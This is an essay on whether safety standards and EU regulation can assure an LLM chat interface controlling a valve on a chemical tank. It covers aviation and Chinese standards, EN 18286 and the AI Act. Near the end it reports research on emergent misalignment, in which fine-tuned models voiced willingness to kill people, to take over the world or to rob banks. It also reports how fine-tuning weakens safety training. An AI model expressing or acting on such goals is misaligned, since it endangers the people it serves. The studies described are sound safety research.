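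Traditional functional safety deals mainly with malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse the function in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they can redesign the function or restrict where the car may use it. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

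This applies to the tank, where the LLM can translate a command perfectly and still cause an overflow. Engineers looking for triggering conditions would ask which liquid levels, phrasings and sensor states make a correct translation dangerous. Arguing that few unknown conditions remain would be harder than it is for a car, because a car performs one task, even on varied roads, while an operator can type anything.

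ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking and conventional functional safety to AI inside vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the selection and checking of data sets, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, before it has the consensus for a full standard. Both documents are too new for accident records to show whether they work.

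### Do software safety standards reduce accidents?

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway, examined whether software safety standards work, building on a workshop the two organised in 2014. It is common to accept software because it conforms to a standard whose effect nobody has measured. Graydon and Holloway call this an unplanned experiment because nobody is collecting the data that would show whether the standard works. They found little compelling evidence that such standards are effective overall, and no agreement on what it would mean for one to work.

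The workshop produced four possible meanings of a standard "working". It might bound the uncertainty about a system's safety. It might help developers avoid or catch particular mistakes. It might raise their competence or keep incompetent firms out of the market. Or it might give certifiers leverage to demand a safer design. Any of these could save lives, but only a bound on uncertainty gives the plant manager the first premise. If a standard works mainly by excluding bad firms, the manager learns little from it about how often a good firm's product will fail.

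An industry's safety record is weak evidence for its standards. Careful firms may both comply with the standard and build safe products, and their care could explain most of the safety. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thinks DO-178B seems effective partly because its prescriptions are sound and people carry them out diligently, but perhaps also because of the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism. Another industry could adopt the standard quickly but would need years to develop that culture. Pilots have also caught some failures. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched violently after a fault in the unit supplying its flight data; the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

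If the extra work at level A prevents faults, level A software should contain fewer faults than level B software. Daniels found no public data on defect rates by level, except one report by Andy German that automated code analysis had shown no significant difference between A and B. This evidence is weak because many anomalies that such tools flag would never cause an accident, but it doesn't support the idea that each level brings a known reduction in risk.

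Counting accidents is not much use either, because nobody expects certified software to fail even once. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose a different account of what certification achieves. Suppose that meeting the standard justifies a probability p that the software contains no faults at all, and that faulty software would fail on any one use with probability q. The chance of n uses without a failure is then

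p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but p does not change. If p is 0.9, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, even over the lifetime of a large fleet. Trouble-free service in the first few aircraft then gives more confidence as the fleet expands. To test the theory, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also suggest checking how many such systems have run without a failure of this kind.

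If this explanation is right, aviation standards work by making it likely that the software is free of faults. LLMs can't benefit from this because their developers and buyers expect them to be wrong on some inputs. The probability p that an LLM is free of faults is therefore practically zero, which leaves only the second term, for software that has faults.

### The conditions behind the good records

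The fields with good records had several advantages that do not come from the text of a standard.

| Condition | Where it held | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Understood failure physics | Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a shell bursts | No. Nobody can derive an error rate from a model's design |
| A bounded function | A boiler holds steam; flight software has specified inputs and outputs | Not by default. A plant can restrict the output to a few commands, but people can phrase requests in countless ways |
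| Stable designs | An aircraft type flies for decades under strict change control | Usually not. Vendors replace models often, though a plant may be able to keep a frozen copy |
| Shared failure data | Insurers recorded boiler explosions; airlines and makers report incidents | Limited. Many operators can keep a near miss to themselves |
| Independent investigation | Air accident investigators have legal powers and access to the evidence | Limited. Outsiders often depend on the developer for logs and access to the model |
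| Power to ground a product | Regulators stopped the 737 MAX worldwide | Partial. A plant can switch off its interface, and the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that the public can download |

Governments could pass laws that largely supply the shared data, the investigators and the power to withdraw a product. A plant or vendor can take some steps to keep a model stable and limit the range of permitted outputs. Understanding why a model fails is a research problem, and no law or contract can determine when it will be solved.

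### The case for an aviation-style regime

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* then collected views from several industries. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, recommended testing high-risk systems rigorously before use and investigating accidents to prevent a recurrence rather than to assign blame. Dennis Yap, who runs an AI start-up, proposed putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers, since aviation does not regulate a radio-controlled plane the way it regulates an A380. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association argued that AI could achieve internationally trusted and independently verifiable safety assurance much faster than aviation did, because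 everyone already knows that this is the goal.

Much of this would be useful even without new insight into LLMs. An investigator could discover that the tank's confirmation screen did not show the liquid level, and a reporting scheme could warn every other plant with the same screen. Boilers also became safer while engineers were still learning why they exploded, so it would be a mistake to wait for a complete theory of large models before setting up investigators.

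Zhang's argument is weaker on the engineering. Aviation's institutions are a known model to work toward, but its regulators can verify a wing or a flight computer because engineers have methods for doing so. Early boiler makers had safety valves and faced strong public pressure to prevent accidents, but explosions continued because the makers lacked the underlying knowledge.

Boiler makers who were unsure about the steel could use a thicker plate, but a plant manager who is unsure about an LLM has no equivalent safety margin to add. A larger or more expensive model may make fewer mistakes on average, but nobody can promise that it is five times less likely to open the valve on a full tank.

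Lessons from one failure may be less useful for preventing others in AI than in other engineering fields. Engineers who find a crack in one aircraft know where to look on every aircraft of that type, and they have years to do it. An AI model can serve a bank, a school and a waterworks on the same day, so a mistake in one setting may reveal little about another. The vendor may have replaced the model before investigators finish, and a fix can unintentionally change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

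There is also less political agreement about AI safety. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law and politics at the National University of Singapore, told the newspaper that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but people disagree about how far to prioritise safety in AI. He thinks the US and China would have to lead. Their competition makes that harder, but it does not prevent a national regulator from investigating an accident at a chemical plant.

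### How aviation is treating machine learning

Aviation has most of the conditions in the table, and it is admitting machine learning slowly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, explains where the existing standards fail. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to individual requirements. Structural coverage is almost meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent.

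A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is drafting a supplement called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Under the draft, developers set requirements for the data used to train and test a model, keep the training and test data separate, and verify the trained model against its requirements. They must then check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer, since training takes place on different equipment. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the software and hardware.

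The first issue covers only models that learn from examples with known answers and do not change in service, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers cannot use it for a function above level C, and it does not cover information security or human factors. Leaving out human factors is a considerable omission because the MCAS crashes depended largely on how pilots reacted, though a separate group is working on the subject.

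The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worries that it will arrive too late to support its own rules. The FAA objects, more fundamentally, that the draft concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the finished model. It wants evidence on matters such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

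Regulators are acting before the document is finished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In the US, the FAA has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because it was low-risk. It is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

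The tank's LLM would most likely fall outside the first issue of the aviation standard. Developers typically train such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and often refine it with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue. A small model trained only on labelled examples would fit the permitted methods. But its developers could not use the standard if the model controlled the valve on a solvent tank with no other safeguard and an overflow could kill people, because the equivalent aircraft function would be level A or B.

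## What current standards for large models require

The first premise holds for a large model only if a standard's requirements have some link to the chance of an accident, even if that link is less precise than the boiler code's. A vendor of industrial AI might offer any of four standards as evidence.

| Standard | Subject | What an assessor examines | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | Metrics and methods for evaluating large models | The model | Recommended national standard in China since February 2025 |
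| YD/T 7173-2026 | Capability to manage the risks of AI systems | The organisation and the protections in its AI systems | Recommended industry standard in China from 1 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Management of AI in any organisation | The organisation | Voluntary international standard |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management at firms that provide AI systems | The provider | Voluntary European standard, with legal effect since October 2026 |

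### Testing the model

GB/T 45288.2 comes closest to examining what the plant would use. It is the second part of *人工智能 大模型* (2025), a series on large models from China's national standards body, 国家标准化管理委员会. According to its introduction, there were over a hundred large models and leaderboards, and users had trouble judging what the products could do. Power grid and railway companies, the Chinese arm of Siemens, and AI developers helped draft it.

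The standard lists 46 tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generating text, images, sound or video. Testers first give a text model 12 basic tasks, such as answering questions and reasoning about causes, and then five harder ones, such as mathematics and writing code. They need at least 200 test items for each ability within a task. They run the test three times and average the results.

One of the harder tasks is producing semi-structured data, such as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange information. The tank's chat interface does something very similar when it turns a sentence into a command for the controller. Testers check that the output has valid syntax and matches the instruction's intent. If the operator types "Open inlet valve for filling", a command that names the inlet valve and the action "open" passes both checks, even if the tank is nearly full.

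For much of the generated output, people score the model from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. One dimension is instruction-following, and output that follows instructions completely gets the top score. An interface that answered an instruction with "the tank is 95 per cent full, are you sure?" might therefore lose marks. Another dimension is harmfulness, which covers bias, violence, discrimination and illegal content, but not physical actions such as opening a valve.

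A model can also score well while failing the cases that matter most to the plant. For many tasks the main measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a plant writes 200 test requests, and the valve should open in 190 and stay shut in 10. A model that always opens the valve scores 95 per cent, though it gets every dangerous case wrong. GB/T 45288.2 includes a note that accuracy is unreliable when the classes are unbalanced. It also defines recall, which here would be the share of the 10 dangerous requests that the model caught, and this model's recall is zero. However, a vendor who quotes only the accuracy figure would still be using a metric from the standard.

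An average over several runs also doesn't show whether the model fails the same requests each time. Three runs of 200 requests give 600 answers, so an average of 99.5 per cent means three wrong answers. The model may have failed the same request in all three runs, in which case an engineer can find the request and block it. Or it may have failed three different requests once each, which is harder to fix because the model answered each of them correctly in the other two runs.

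The standard sets no passing score, even though testers may move on to the harder tasks only after the model has passed the basic ones. A vendor's claim of conformity therefore means only that somebody measured the model in the prescribed way, which is useful to a buyer comparing two models. The plant could also use the method with its own requests, each paired with a low and a high liquid level. That test would be directly relevant to the tank, as long as the interface receives the level as part of its input. The plant would still have to decide how many wrong openings it can accept.

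### Grading the risks

YD/T 7173 also covers the organisation around the model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. 宋 (2026) describes the standard in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

A firm that follows the standard works through a checklist of risks over the life of an AI system. The checklist lists possible sources and controls for each kind of risk. The firm then grades each risk as severe, high, medium or low by the size of its potential effects. A low risk could cause a small loss of property or reputation, while a severe one could halt an organisation's key business or seriously damage its property. The firm treats any risk it cannot accept as a "hidden danger" and sorts these dangers into three classes.

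This would at least separate the two kinds of tank. An overflow of clean water would probably be graded low risk and a solvent fire severe, and someone at the firm would have to think about the fire to grade it. But as 宋 describes them, the grades rank only the consequences and, unlike the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, don't limit how often a failure may happen. A vendor could grade the overflow as severe and install the matching control without knowing whether the control makes an overflow ten times less likely or only slightly less likely.

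The standard also requires AI systems to be able to control risk in eight respects, including reliability, controllability, transparency and accountability. To a plant engineer, reliability means a low rate of failure, but under that heading 宋 reports a requirement for a value alignment mechanism, which makes harmful or inappropriate output less likely. This mechanism would probably not block an "open" command, because the command contains nothing inappropriate. The accountability requirement, a model audit that independently verifies how the system ran and what it produced, may be more useful to the plant. After a near miss, such an audit could show that nobody had connected the level reading to the interface.

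CAICT plans to try out the standard in fields such as finance and medicine, so evidence on whether it reduces accidents in process plants will take longer to gather.

### Managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society. It then chooses controls and must justify leaving out any listed in an annex to the standard. But it sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept, and auditors check whether it follows them. Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate even if one accepted one wrong valve command in every hundred and the other accepted one in every million.

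Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. A provider is, roughly, the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission decided that following ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough to meet Article 17. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said this was because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different objectives.

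The definitions of risk illustrate the first reason. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include an uncertain sales forecast. The AI Act defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Functional safety engineers use the second meaning, which is also the relevant one for judging physical hazards such as an overflowing tank. The standard's assessment of effects on people narrows the gap, but evidently not enough for the Commission.

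CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, wrote EN 18286 to do what ISO/IEC 42001 could not. iTeh Standards, an online shop, reproduces the opening pages of the October 2025 draft in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In the draft, "quality" means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to providers. Its clauses cover matters such as staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

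Some of this would help the plant. If the same chat interface overfills a tank at another site, a vendor with a working system of this kind records the complaint, looks for the cause, changes the product and, if the incident is serious, reports it. The first plant may then get a fix before its own tank overflows. EN 18286 thus gives each vendor a small version of aviation's incident reporting, limited to its own products.

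The link to a particular failure rate is much weaker. The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the vendor planned for 98 per cent of commands to be correct and achieved that, its system was effective by this definition, even though two commands in every hundred were wrong. The draft has no normative references, so it makes no other standard compulsory. A vendor could follow it without applying IEC 61508 to the interface.

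CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks in a larger set of standards. For the tank engineer, that description is more accurate than the article's earlier statement that "This standard changes everything."

### How a European standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, EU product law has set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission starts the process by requesting standards. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and amended the request in 2025. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and advise on the law, but they do not write the text or vote on it.

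An annex to each standard maps its requirements to provisions of the law. National standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it. EN 18286 went out for comment in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. At that point it was a finished standard but had no special legal effect.

The Commission then decides whether the standard matches the law. For AI it relies on its own staff, though it can use outside consultants. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 was the first standard to reach this stage under the AI Act. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard applied from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory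 purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

Bisconti and Galisai explain that the presumption of conformity that follows from citation shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply. The provider can point to a method that the Commission has already accepted, and no longer has to defend every detail of its own. The presumption can also end, because the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation if an EU country or the European Parliament formally objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the law.

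This rule concerns legal proof and is not an estimate of risk. The Commission compares the text of a standard with the text of the law. That comparison can be thorough without showing how often products that follow the standard will fail.

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. Other articles of the Act regulate the AI system more directly. Article 9 requires risk management, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. iTeh Standards lists the risk management standard, EN 18228, as still under development. CEN-CENELEC says the wider set of standards will also support areas including cybersecurity and logging. Separate documents cover related subjects, such as security (ETSI EN 304 223) and functional safety (ISO/IEC TS 22440), but EN 18286 was the first to give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

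A vendor could therefore have a legal presumption that its testing procedures are adequate, but not that the tested product is. The vendor may also be the only party that has assessed the product, because under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses conformity itself, without an outside body.

### Which industrial systems the EU rules cover, and when

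The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI safety components in products already covered by EU product law have until 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to allow time for the missing standards to be developed, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed.

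The Act applies to systems already in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A waterworks that installs the chat interface in November 2027 and does not change it significantly could remain exempt from the high-risk rules for years. A vendor that updates its model often would be less likely to remain exempt, though this depends largely on what counts as a significant change.

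Whether the interface is high-risk depends on what it is for and what it can do. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system in a regulated product can be a safety component either because its maker intends it to perform a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that improves the efficiency of a gas appliance. The software qualifies if a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even if its maker sees it only as a way to save fuel. By the same reasoning, an interface that opens a valve on a solvent tank could be a safety component of a regulated product even though nobody sells it as a safety device.

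The vendor could not avoid the classification by adding a confirmation button. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Splitting the interface into smaller AI systems would not avoid the classification either, because the guidelines treat linked systems that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

The EU's rules for AI in machinery have been changing. The May draft named the Machinery Regulation among the laws whose products can bring an AI safety component under the high-risk rules. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended the Machinery Regulation along with the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation law. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to toys and medical devices, while sector laws contain most of the AI requirements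 for cars, aircraft and trains. Because the Omnibus changed the Machinery Regulation itself, the maker of a filling machine with an AI safety component should work from the amended versions of both that regulation and the AI Act, and be wary of advice written before July 2026.

### The case for general standards

Bisconti and Galisai accept that AI is hard to test but still think standards are necessary. A law can require a vendor to manage risk, but engineers cannot act on that requirement, and auditors cannot check it, until somebody breaks it down into tasks and records. Without a shared method, each vendor would invent its own proof of safety and each assessor would have to interpret it.

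The most practical part of their case is traceability, meaning that standards should require a documented path from each hazard to a control, and from each control to a test. At the tank, the hazard is an "open" command when the level is above 90 per cent. The control might be a level check between the LLM and the controller, and the test might be a series of commands at 91, 95 and 99 per cent. A plant engineer can read this record in a few minutes and notice that it has no entry for a failed level sensor, which a vendor's general assurance about safety would not reveal.

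Bisconti and Galisai also answer the objection that nobody can reproduce a test on a model whose outputs vary. They say the measured property should be reproducible, even if the exact wording of each output is not. A laboratory would first fix the model version and the random seed to get a baseline, then vary the conditions and report how much the result changed. In the tank's case, it might find that the interface refuses 99 per cent of unsafe commands in the baseline test and 93 per cent when operators use their own words. The vendor would supply the test environment so that others could repeat the work. For models that can trigger actions in other systems, they propose logging each action with its parameters, so that an investigator could see exactly what reached the valve.

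Requirements like these set a minimum that a vendor cannot honestly meet without doing some hazard analysis. Some careless firms may improve or leave the market, a benefit that Graydon and Holloway's workshop also identified. The minimum may still be too low for a solvent tank.

The lack of numerical limits is deliberate. A standard that covers every sector cannot set a meaningful error rate, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and that documents for each sector, which they call profiles, add the limits. A rail profile and a clinical profile could then use the same family of robustness tests with quite different thresholds.

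A profile for process plants might allow at most one wrong opening in 10,000 requests made while the tank is over 90 per cent full. Conformity would then start to support the first premise, provided that the tests could show the limit was met. If the profile sets no such limit, the engineer has to choose one without guidance from the general standard.

### Requirements that are too loose or aimed at the firm

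The Commission also found fault with the AI standards when it had about a dozen officials review all the drafts in February 2025. The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman did not list the problems clause by clause, so readers cannot tell from it which drafts were too loose or whether later versions are better.

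For the tank, loose wording would matter most in the robustness requirements. "Appropriate level" is a reasonable phrase for a law that covers both recruitment software and waterworks. If a standard merely repeated it, a vendor could test the interface with ten harmless requests, decide that this was appropriate and claim conformity. The European Commission's review checklist is meant to prevent this. It says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable.

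Another criterion on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this criterion badly because it is a management system standard, and its October 2025 draft has one clause on resources and another on competence. This may not be a mistake by the drafters, since Article 17 itself regulates how the provider organises its work, and a standard for that article could hardly avoid doing the same.

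The mismatch still matters to buyers because the AI Act is a product safety law, and people who know the CE mark from electrical goods may assume that a standard cited under it describes a safe product. The first standard cited under the Act sets out how a provider should organise its work. If the duty to test for robustness appears mainly as a duty to have a testing procedure, a vendor can meet it with a procedure that never tests the nearly full tank.

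Consumer groups do not seem to see this as a reason to reject EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed from the beginning. According to the article, the standard should strengthen safeguards for consumers, and it usefully turns legal duties into processes that others can verify. The article is not neutral, since it comes from the bodies that publish the standard, but the point about verification has some merit because an outsider can check whether a process exists more easily than whether a model is robust.

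### Drafting in private

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes and working documents. It also argued that large technology companies dominate the work.

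The Commission answered in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also said it has no record of the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

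The European Commission addressed the balance of interests by citing a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. It added that industry has to play a central part because the work needs its technical knowledge. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards. The questionnaire is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates, but it does not show who wrote the important clauses. Without the experts' affiliations, outsiders also cannot check whether an "independent" expert has a large developer as a client.

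In the European Ombudsman's letter of May 2026, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations. On 27 November she went further and asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how those organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's February arguments came nine months before this request, so they do not address it.

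A privately drafted standard can still be sound. ASME's boiler rules rested on a calculation that anyone could check, regardless of who drafted them. A requirement for "adequate" testing of an LLM has no such calculation behind it, so readers have to rely more on the drafters' judgement.

A plant manager could learn from the minutes whether the drafters discussed physical processes, or whether somebody proposed a numerical limit and why the others rejected it. The standard itself should be easier to obtain than the minutes. After a 2024 court ruling, the European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and it says EN 18286 became one of them when its reference appeared in the Official Journal.

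## Emergent behaviour and the limits of specification

The standards that a vendor of industrial AI might offer today do not mention a nearly full tank, but a standard for process plants could. Such a standard would be enough only if people can specify the hazards and the required behaviour in advance, which is the second premise. The usual objection is that large models show emergent behaviour, which nobody specified or predicted from their parts, training or earlier tests.

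People use "emergent" to describe several things. An ability can appear abruptly as developers build larger models. Training on one subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Behaviour can also arise when several AI agents interact with each other, or when a model interacts with a plant. Systems engineers call safety itself emergent because it is a property of the whole plant rather than of any single part. These kinds of emergence threaten the premise to very different degrees.

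### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance is little better than guessing up to some threshold size and then improves sharply, so extending the curve from smaller models would not have predicted the ability. In an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

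*Emergence* (2025) quotes a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Accuracy counts a nearly right answer as wrong. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, p⁵ goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks much more like an ability appearing suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many parts of each answer were wrong, performance improved smoothly.

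Berti and colleagues object that an answer to a sum can have only one wrong digit and still be off by 7,000. They also describe experiments in which jumps still appeared under metrics that give partial credit. In one, researchers trained at least 200 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting point. The models clustered into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a jump even though the odds of success had risen gradually. An analysis of thousands of models on a public leaderboard found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks, though gains became unpredictable above a certain size. According to Berti and colleagues, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) draws on complexity science to argue that a performance curve cannot show that an ability is emergent,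 and that researchers have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the ability.

A plant manager can leave most of this to the researchers. A command that names the right action but the wrong valve is still a failure, so the all-or-nothing metric is the relevant one, whatever causes scores on it to jump. The people writing a standard need to know whether they can forecast what the next model will be able to do.

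The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. That prediction soon proved wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the tank's hazard analysis assumes that the LLM can't navigate the plant's network, that assumption may not hold for the next version. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, yet standards can take three years to write.

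### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, though the new training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment.

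*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the original study's controls, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant giving people bad code without telling them.

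In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect well beyond code when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and vehicle maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice made suggestions such as robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

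Other replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 openly available models, only two showed it in both training runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in all four models tested, with each of three data sets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

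A vendor might fine-tune the chat interface on operator logs, maintenance records and procedures. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples and found mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong. A plant's maintenance records are unlikely to be wrong that often, so an openly malicious chat interface is an unlikely result. However, logs can also contain years of operators silencing alarms or bypassing a level switch to save time, and the model would learn these as correct behaviour. None of these experiments used plant logs, so it is unclear whether learning such habits would affect the model's other behaviour.

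Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, a less dramatic risk but one with more evidence behind it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes this in a model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. It also cites a finding that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm, and plant operating procedures consist largely of numbered lists. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety. These studies mostly measure safety as the refusal of harmful requests, so they do not show how much fine-tuning would affect the risk of wrong valve commands. They are still a good reason to test the fine-tuned model rather than rely on results for the original.

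The vendor has some remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping earlier could avoid it in five of the seven training runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the learning. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from one model with about 120 examples of secure code. They also found a pattern inside the model that became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were wrong, before any misbehaviour appeared in tests. But repairs can be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common mitigations reduced misbehaviour but left some that appeared only after particular prompts, including harmless ones.

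A standard could now require any of these remedies, because researchers have described the problem. Before 2025, the writers of a standard would have had little reason to require the maker of a car-repair assistant to test it for harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as a recommendation to rob a bank.

### Interaction and the plant as a whole

Suppose the plant adds a second AI agent, which runs the tank's outlet pump when electricity is cheap. The chat interface reads a level of 70 per cent and opens the inlet valve, assuming the pump is running as usual, but the new agent has postponed pumping until midnight. The tank overflows even though both agents did what their vendors specified.

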